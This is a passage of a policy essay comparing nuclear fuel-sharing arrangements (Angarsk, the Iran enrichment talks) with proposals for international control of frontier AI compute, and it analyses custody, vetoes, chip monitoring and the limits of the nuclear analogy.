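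When that fell through, Russia turned the idea into the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk, a company next to the fuel reserve but separate from it. It was open to countries that did not plan to develop sensitive technology themselves, and foreign members would get no access to Russian enrichment technology (Loukianova, 2008, *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*). The centre therefore asked its members for something close to the renunciation that the Board left out of its fuel bank. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took stakes.

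In talks that Oman mediated in the spring of 2025, the United States and Iran discussed a regional consortium to produce fuel for Iran and neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. American officials wanted the plant outside Iran. Iranian officials said they might join a consortium, but not as a substitute for enrichment at home. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June, and the talks stopped.

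The country that hosts the plant has custody of it. If the plant is in Iran, foreign engineers could notice if someone changed the pipework or diverted uranium, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines. A limit on enrichment would leave less margin than it seems to, because uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had roughly 70 percent of the enrichment work needed to make material for a bomb. If the plant is in another country, Iran would have only shares and a promise of enriched uranium, as it did with Eurodif.

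Sealed centrifuges that operators cannot copy would reduce the risk that a host country learns the technology. They would help less with Iran, which already builds its own.

The later negotiations focused on the uranium that Iran had already enriched. In June 2026, American officials said Iran had agreed to dilute it as part of a deal to end that year's war (Gulf News, *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*, 2026). In September, Iran also offered to transfer the diluted uranium to a third party (Harisi, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026). A draft agreement in October still included a possible transfer to another country, with China and Russia as guarantors (i24NEWS, *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country*, 2026). But the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled out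 any transfer (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

Kazakhstan has said it is willing to take Iran's uranium stockpile, the head of the IAEA told the Financial Times in May (Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026)). The uranium could not go into the fuel bank under its host agreement, which allows no uranium enriched above 4.95 percent and at most 60 cylinders, all of which the IAEA has already filled. Iran and the IAEA would need a new agreement on who owned the uranium, who could move it and whether Iran could ever have it back.

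Saudi Arabia could complicate any limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. The United States announced a civilian nuclear agreement with Riyadh in July, and American officials insisted that it contained safeguards (Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *Saudi nuclear deal adds new wrinkle if Iran talks resume* (2026) suggested that the agreement could strengthen Iran's bargaining position. Saudi Arabia had long refused to rule out enrichment, and if it kept that option, Iran would have a good argument against giving up its own. A joint enrichment plant could in principle put both countries under the same rules.

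No consortium has been set up. On 10 November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing Al Arabiya, described a Qatari and Pakistani plan that would cap enrichment in Iran at 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran would keep enriching on its own soil under the plan, so a regional plant could only supplement its national programme, as Iranian officials had wanted in 2025.

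## Proposals for international control of frontier compute

The plan for a shared enrichment plant in the Gulf ran into the question of which country would host the machines. International control of frontier compute raises the same question about data centres, and most proposals avoid it by leaving the chips with their current owners. They would instead give an international body some authority to decide who may train the most capable AI systems or buy advanced chips.

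Many proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the paid work that people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The proposals usually give the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes making access to chips depend on domestic regulation.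 *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) combines inspection with controls built into the chips. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to companies that people and governments worldwide could invest in.

| Proposal | Title | Custody | Allocation authority | Who could block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The body owns the AI models; ownership of the chips is not stated | Host countries, with half the compute in the United States | The body approves frontier training and sets terms for non-members | United States; also any four of the nine founders, on major decisions |
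| MIRI's draft treaty | Present owners | Present owners, or monitored data centres | The body approves chip transfers and large training runs | United States and China, each alone |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Present owners | Present owners | Chip imports depend on certified regulation | Chip-exporting states, by refusing to export |
| Gomes's inspection system | Present owners | Present owners | Member states can cut violators off from governed chips | Parties whose signatures enforcement requires |
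| Bostrom's open investment | Companies and their shareholders | Companies | Companies, under national law | Host government |

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill calls his note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would build the models under contract, much as aerospace firms built Intelsat's satellites. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down or stop when the work became dangerous.

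The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that respect the project's rules would receive 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would get no votes.

The United States could therefore take most decisions alone, and the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If countries bought all the shares on offer, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the agreement of five other founders.

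The rule on votes would restrain the United States much less if companies bought most of the 23 percent. If they bought all of it, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of them. That 67.5 percent share would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, so only the rule about founders would restrain it. MacAskill's main proposal includes that rule, but the draft treaty text in his appendix leaves it out.

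The treaty text in the appendix also loosens the ban on training outside the project. In the main proposal, members agree to stop all frontier training outside it. Under the treaty text, they could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research.

Countries that stay out of the project but respect the limit would count as "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut everyone else out of trade in AI.

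Good standing alone would give China roughly 0.9 percent of the shares, because half of the 10 percent is divided equally among countries and half by population, and China has about 17 percent of the world's people. A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board. China could buy more shares, and MacAskill wants it to join. He left Taiwan out of the founders partly to make that easier, but he presumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

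Intelsat is the obvious precedent, and it suggests that outsiders would distrust the project. The Soviet Union objected to an American majority and stayed out, but its rival satellite system remained small. A rival Chinese AGI project could matter far more. The demand that outsiders stop their own work also resembles the American plan of 1946, under which Soviet diplomats expected to lose every vote on the Atomic Development Authority. MacAskill lists China's likely absence as a drawback that could lead to a race or a conflict. He argues that a project led by the United Nations would be less feasible and more prone to stalemate, while an American government project would give other countries even less say.

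To guard against American abuse, he would put half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

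Suppose the project builds AGI and the American government sends troops to the data centres on its soil. The government gains half the project's chips, but the other founders shut the machines down. It can't use the stored copies of the model unless five other founders consent. The project's security is weakest if a model is running when the troops arrive, because a chip normally needs the decrypted weights to run it. Engineers would have to prevent anyone in the building from copying those weights out of the machines.

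MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the American data centres over an unrelated quarrel. Bostrom describes a better arrangement for a similar purpose. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and four messages are required, the data centres keep running when five countries stop sending, but shut down when a sixth stops. No country can shut them down alone, although a determined host could try to replace the chips or disable the lock.

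The United States would have to agree to all this. Forethought's earlier paper on Intelsat points out that the country depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. MacAskill suggests that the allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or sell it to China instead. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, and expects governments to behave differently only if they believe AGI is close.

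### Two vetoes over monitored chips

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty would gather most AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, but would not transfer ownership to governments or an international body. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned.

The rules would start at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university with 64 H100s would have to declare them within 120 days, and the authorities could move them to a monitored data centre, where the university would use them over the internet. It would still own the chips but would need approval to sell or move them. Inspectors could require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

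The university could train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone. Its 64 chips would reach that limit in about two days. Above it, the university would have to submit its code and data to the treaty's technical body. Two inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would then have to approve the run in writing, even if the university were in Brazil. Above 10^24 FLOP, which the chips would reach in about six months, training would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception, such as for medicine. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that amount.

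The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either country could also veto anything the technical body did. The body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

A veto over enforcement is more dangerous than a veto over a training run, which is fairly harmless because it leaves the chips idle. The council decides whether a country has broken the treaty, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, much as the Soviet Union could have used its Security Council veto to protect itself in 1946. That precedent suggests the council would be unable to act in the cases that matter most.

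The proposal gets around this by letting governments act on their own. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Henry Wallace had similarly argued against Baruch that governments could punish a violator whatever the Security Council's rules. The arrangement invites abuse, since a government could call a rival's data centre a threat and bomb it. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker might have a veto there.

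Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force against programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. They think explicit limits would help prevent misuse by requiring an attacker to explain publicly what it was targeting, state when it would stop, and give up any claim to territory.

Other countries would have little say. They could join the council only if its members let them in, and the two governments could amend the treaty for everybody. Reagan had objected to a weaker version of this amendment power in the seabed convention, where three-quarters of the members could bind the rest to amendments. The drafters argue that a small council can react faster, and that other countries would join for security and for access to chips, since members would generally not sell chips to outsiders.

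MIRI's team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could hold back countries that refuse to join. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. When Britain left Euratom, it kept all its plutonium, and nobody tried to stop it.

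The proposal discusses two other weaknesses in its draft treaty. First, chips would continue to exist, so a government that openly broke the treaty might need little time to build a dangerous system. It might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories. The proposal keeps the chips because people benefit from them, and relies on monitoring and enforcement to deter a breach. Second, tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The proposal considers the present course worse, because one company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

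### Chips in return for restrictions

Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if it regulated large training runs at home and an International AI Agency certified its system. MIRI's draft offers a similar bargain, as does MacAskill's project, whose members could buy frontier chips. O'Keefe, writing for Lawfare, an American legal publication, draws a parallel with Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations.

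These bargains are closer to the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to a fuel bank, because none of the proposals sets aside a stock of compute under neutral control for a country whose supplier cuts it off. They rely on suppliers to deliver chips to countries that follow the rules, and they enforce those rules by threatening to cut off supply.

India's experience at Tarapur suggests that customers would distrust such a bargain, and a recent case gives them another reason to. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, for all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. AMC Insights (2026) reports that the stated reason proved overstated and that the government lifted the order on 1 July. India could keep running Tarapur for a while on fuel it already had, but a customer who uses a model over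 the internet has no such reserve.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that few countries would be suppliers. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries host cloud data centres that offer the chips needed for AI. The rest could end up with a control system that they "can use but cannot govern", much as the non-aligned states expected to become permanent customers for enriched uranium.

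Gomes wants regional bodies, such as the African Union or the South American trade bloc Mercosur, to check compliance themselves. He also worries that governments would deny computing power to political opponents or use chip controls to favour their own companies. Under his safeguards, several parties would have to sign any order to switch off chips remotely, auditors could inspect a record of every shutdown, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them.

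Requiring several signatures makes a political cut-off harder, but also makes it harder to stop a real violator. The trade-off depends on how many signatures the system needs and who holds the keys. The requirement would not help a customer whose supplier refused to ship new chips. A country in that position would need a second supplier or a reserve held by someone else.

### Open investment in companies

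The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks treaties take too long and governments break them too easily. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments from many countries would buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. No international body would own anything or decide who could use AGI. Bostrom considers the present situation an imperfect version of this model and mainly wants governments to avoid nationalising AI.

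Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many. To create a monopoly, the American government could license only one company and let it buy its rivals.

Investors might not get much control. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with one, ten and a thousand votes each. Suppose a company issues 90 one-vote shares, 9 ten-vote shares and 1 thousand-vote share. If foreigners could buy only the one-vote shares and bought all of them, they would receive 90 percent of the profits but have 7.6 percent of the votes. The holder of the thousand-vote share would have 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but he expects founders to keep some of the strongest shares. He also suggests reserving the strongest shares for citizens of countries that agree to rules on responsible AI.

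The closest precedent is Iran's stake in Eurodif, from which Iran never received any uranium. Bostrom would answer that investors can rely on American property law more than on an international agreement. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a ratified treaty. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, including property owned by foreigners.

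Compensation protects an investor better than it protects a customer. France eventually repaid Iran's loan with interest, but Iran still had no fuel. Bostrom accepts that the American government could restrict foreign sales of powerful AI for military reasons, and that China would probably continue its own projects. He claims only that rivals would have more reason to race against an American government project, because they could not own any part of it.

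Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer. On a scale from 0 (equal ownership) to 1 (one person owning everything), he puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. His model's advantage is small, and ownership figures are a poor guide to control. When the online forum LessWrong republished the paper, one commenter objected that the model would reward founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Another replied that governments could tax extreme gains heavily without abandoning the model.

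### Licences and inspectors

Scholefield and colleagues' *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require close oversight of any AI development above a certain amount of compute. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and governance. The developers would keep ownership of their chips and models.

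Under Gomes's proposal, chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a threshold and check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities but keep running. An agency modelled on the IAEA would review the records and investigate anything odd, such as a pattern of use that did not match what the owner had declared. If an owner kept breaking the rules, the agency could suspend the owner's certificate and then refer the case to another international body. Member states would have to impose the penalties themselves.

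This is close to how the IAEA works, and it has the same weakness in enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but a veto there can block action. Abuse is less of a danger, because an inspectorate that doesn't own or distribute compute has little to withhold. Lilienthal's consultants would still object that a government could change its mind.

The technology is a more immediate obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". These mechanisms include chips that reliably measure their own use and ways to prove how much training has taken place without revealing trade secrets. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, so their treaty would begin with inspectors inside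 the data centres.

### Where governments and companies stand

As of early December 2026, no government had proposed that an international body own or allocate frontier compute. MIRI proposes reaching its treaty in stages. Countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. Verified limits on training would come later, followed by the full treaty.

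The United States and China are roughly at the start of talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

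Britain's plan is broader but looser. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks could develop into something like licensing with inspection, but a government could accept all four parts without giving an international body any power over its chips.

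AI companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A national government would be the regulator, so this would be national rather than international licensing.

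OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that developers could easily game that measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. He offered to work with OpenAI on it and published Anthropic's figures.

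## How frontier compute differs from nuclear material

Many of these proposals treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) recommends this because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that governments can control. In January 2026 Dario Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to NDTV, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy".

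*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) draws a more careful parallel. Chips process data much as centrifuges process uranium, so a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant and a trained model to enriched uranium. An international body that owned chips would therefore resemble the proposed Atomic Development Authority, which was to own the plants, more than Euratom, which owns material. The body would still have to settle who owned the models.

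### Durability and growth

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a government that hides some can still use it a generation later. Chips go out of date much sooner. Epoch AI finds that, about four years after their launch, older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the total computing power of all Nvidia chips.

Growth in supply is a bigger problem for an owner than ageing. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. Suppose an international body took title today to every AI chip sold so far, and to none sold afterwards. If the pace held, the world's total computing power from AI chips would also double every nine months. The body's share would fall to half after nine months and to about one-sixteenth after three years,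 or four doublings.

| Time from now | World's computing power (now = 1) | Share of a body that owns only today's chips | Share of a body that owns only new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 months | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 years | 16 | 6% | 94% |

The pace may not hold. Growth was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, although these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. But the body's share of computing power would fall even if sales stopped growing. At the recent pace, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all the computing power sold to date. Twelve more quarters at that level would leave the owner of today's chips with about 29 percent of the total.

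Taking title to the existing stock of chips is therefore of little use unless the body also controls new ones. It could take title to each new chip at the factory, or supervise whatever chips operators install in data centres. Either way, it would have to keep renewing its control, whereas an agency that locked up a stock of plutonium would still have practically all of it after three years.

Growth would also let the body take title only to new chips and still own about 94 percent of the world's computing power within three years, without confiscating any existing ones. Paying for the chips would be much harder. Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, whereas donors set up the IAEA's fuel bank with $150 million. The body would probably need an arrangement like Euratom's, in which the users pay.

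Old chips keep working, so how much their ageing matters depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a rival will pull ahead, it cares about shares of total compute, and a three-year-old stock is a minor worry. But a fixed amount of compute may be enough for a small group to train a model that can help with a biological weapon, and a government that fears this has to treat old chips as dangerous for as long as they run.

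A compute reserve modelled on the IAEA's fuel bank would become less useful as its chips aged. The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium can stay in Kazakhstan for decades and still fuel a reactor, but stored chips would soon be a poor substitute for the ones a customer had lost. A useful reserve would have to be a right to computing time in working data centres, whose operators keep replacing the equipment.

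### Few makers, for now

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because fewer companies make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts trade in equipment and materials that a weapons programme could use. According to Belfield, each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, on machines that only ASML sells, so an agency counting new chips would have few factories to visit.

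Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations of what control can achieve. They expect today's dominant firms to lose their dominance, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up and could eventually reproduce the technology. Export controls add to those reasons. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry.

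Experts disagree about how close China is to self-sufficiency in chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments put it years if not decades away, while a study that Ansari cites found Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chinese sites are still far smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

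The usefulness of the concentration may depend on timing. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the makers' leverage has eroded by about 2032. Intelsat's monopoly weakened in a similar way once Europe had its own rocket.

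### Finding chips and finding plutonium

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, which helps customs officers find them at borders and inspectors identify them. Chips have no such signature, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and smugglers have taken advantage of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

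At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by MIRI's figure for 16 of them, $3 billion would buy up to 96,000. If someone gathered that many at one site and each ran at 10^15 FLOP per second, they could match the training run of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, in about two months. Epoch AI estimates that run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and part of the money paid for the rest of the servers.

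Large data centres are much easier to find than crates of chips. They draw as much power as a city and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Without any inspectors, Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold by about the start of 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies such figures by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, which gives more than 25 gigawatts, compared with the Netherlands' peak demand of 19. A frontier data centre is probably easier to spot than a hidden centrifuge plant, because the plant uses so little electricity.

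But even a small accounting error would leave many chips untracked. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide around the start of 2026. A register that missed 1 percent of them would omit 150,000, more than the largest site had in mid-2024. Nine months later, 1 percent would be 300,000.

Inspectors who find a site also need to determine what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise the work.

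Judging whether a finished model is dangerous is harder still. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish missile types by measuring their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no such test, because researchers cannot yet draw evidence of danger from a model's inner workings that all experts would accept.

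Developers might also learn to train models without large sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, and Ansari quotes researchers who find it unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. A developer could also split one large job among several cloud companies. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, equal to 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If cloud companies only had to report jobs larger than 10^22 FLOP and didn't share their records, none of them would notice the full training run.

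### Civilian demand and the missing safe form

In 1946 hardly anyone outside governments wanted uranium for its energy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear during the Baruch Plan negotiations, whereas companies around the world already depend on AI. Horowitz and Kahn object to the comparison with nuclear technology mainly because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is a general-purpose technology and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons.

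Most AI chips aren't used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 11 percent of the world total at the time. A body that owned every chip would therefore mostly be renting them to banks, hospitals and online shops. Lilienthal's consultants rejected a monopoly over the whole of atomic energy when the field was far smaller. Coal and steel are a better comparison than uranium in this respect, and the High Authority dealt with the problem by letting the owners keep their mills.

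Supporters of compute controls answer that a body can ignore nearly all of this. Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten of the world's largest companies, since nobody else can afford a frontier training run. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to specialised AI chips, but admit that as technology improves, uncontrolled hardware will become good enough for some risky uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, also excludes consumer graphics chips and leaves open whether someone could use them to break an agreement.

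Nuclear material is also easier to control because it has a fairly safe form, low-enriched uranium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent, because civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, and that restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible".

Individual chips can't be sorted into safe and dangerous, since the same chip can help train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But keeping quantities small can provide some safety. Lilienthal's consultants classed small reactors as safe because of their size, and 16 chips in a university laboratory are harmless for much the same reason. This safeguard would weaken if distributed training keeps improving, because a thousand laboratories could then pool their chips over the internet.

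Engineers have suggested building limits into the chips so that owners could not connect too many of them. Ansari considers this speculative, and cites research showing that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the network capacity it used to need. Another option is to rent out computing time in monitored data centres, but this safeguard lasts only as long as the monitoring. Low-enriched uranium, by contrast, stays low-enriched after inspections end unless someone enriches it further.

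### Copies and better methods

Spies stole nuclear secrets from the start, yet few countries have built bombs, partly because a design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A trained model's weights, by contrast, are a file, and anyone who copies it avoids the cost of training. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation of the nuclear analogy. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a moderately skilled person could use published weights without a frontier data centre.

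Fine-tuning a copied model, which means training it further for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in its original training. Measured by the share of work remaining, a model that its developer considers harmless when it publishes the weights may therefore be much closer to a dangerous version than reactor fuel is to a bomb, even though the fuel has already had most of the enrichment work.

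Developers often publish their models' weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. The gap in hacking skills was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI. Even if an international body kept its own models perfectly secure, a developer outside the agreement could release something similar within a year. The Atomic Development Authority could at least have tried to recover fuel it had leased to a reactor, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

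Controls would therefore have to reach beyond chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes securing companies' algorithms and data, as well as the weights of models that could automate forbidden research. The closest precedent it finds for international export controls on a type of software is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and related technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. A less encouraging precedent is the US government's failed attempt to stop the spread of open-source encryption programs, which Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study.

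Defenders of compute controls reply that training a model takes physical resources, even though the model itself is a file. Belfield stresses the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of frontier training. Somebody has to assemble the chips and supply the electricity before there is a file to steal. Running copies also takes hardware, so a group that wanted to use stolen AI for forbidden research on a large scale would need unmonitored chips as well as the weights. This argument is strongest for models that don't exist yet and weak for those already in circulation.

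Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Bomb designers can use less plutonium too, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows the minimum for AI. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Training limits would have the same problem. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A treaty that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP would cover that model now, but after about three years and four months a developer could train an equally dangerous one within the limit. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement would eventually have this effect. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more and more ordinary users.

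The leading developers have also used better methods to build stronger models, and the computing power used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A body that controlled the largest sites could probably still govern the most capable new systems, while older capabilities spread to people with less computing power. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability becomes widely available more than whether it does. The delay would be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare defences.

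### How reviewers judge the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that nuclear institutions are the wrong starting point. They describe the system around the IAEA as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They prefer to build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also recommend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a model, although The Metals Company is now trying to get around its seabed rules with American permits.

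Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none fits perfectly. In his view, a nuclear-style system would suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, needs large resources, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. If he is right, the choice of system depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve.

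Scholars mostly use the nuclear case more loosely than either side of this argument implies. Hatz found that they borrow its theories of deterrence and arms control, and that the 1946 plans make it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI seriously. A recurring point in the studies Hatz reviewed is that AI has had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed everyone the danger of nuclear weapons. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

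The argument continued through autumn 2026, when Gibbons (2026) warned in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) were more hopeful about checking compliance, arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier AI.

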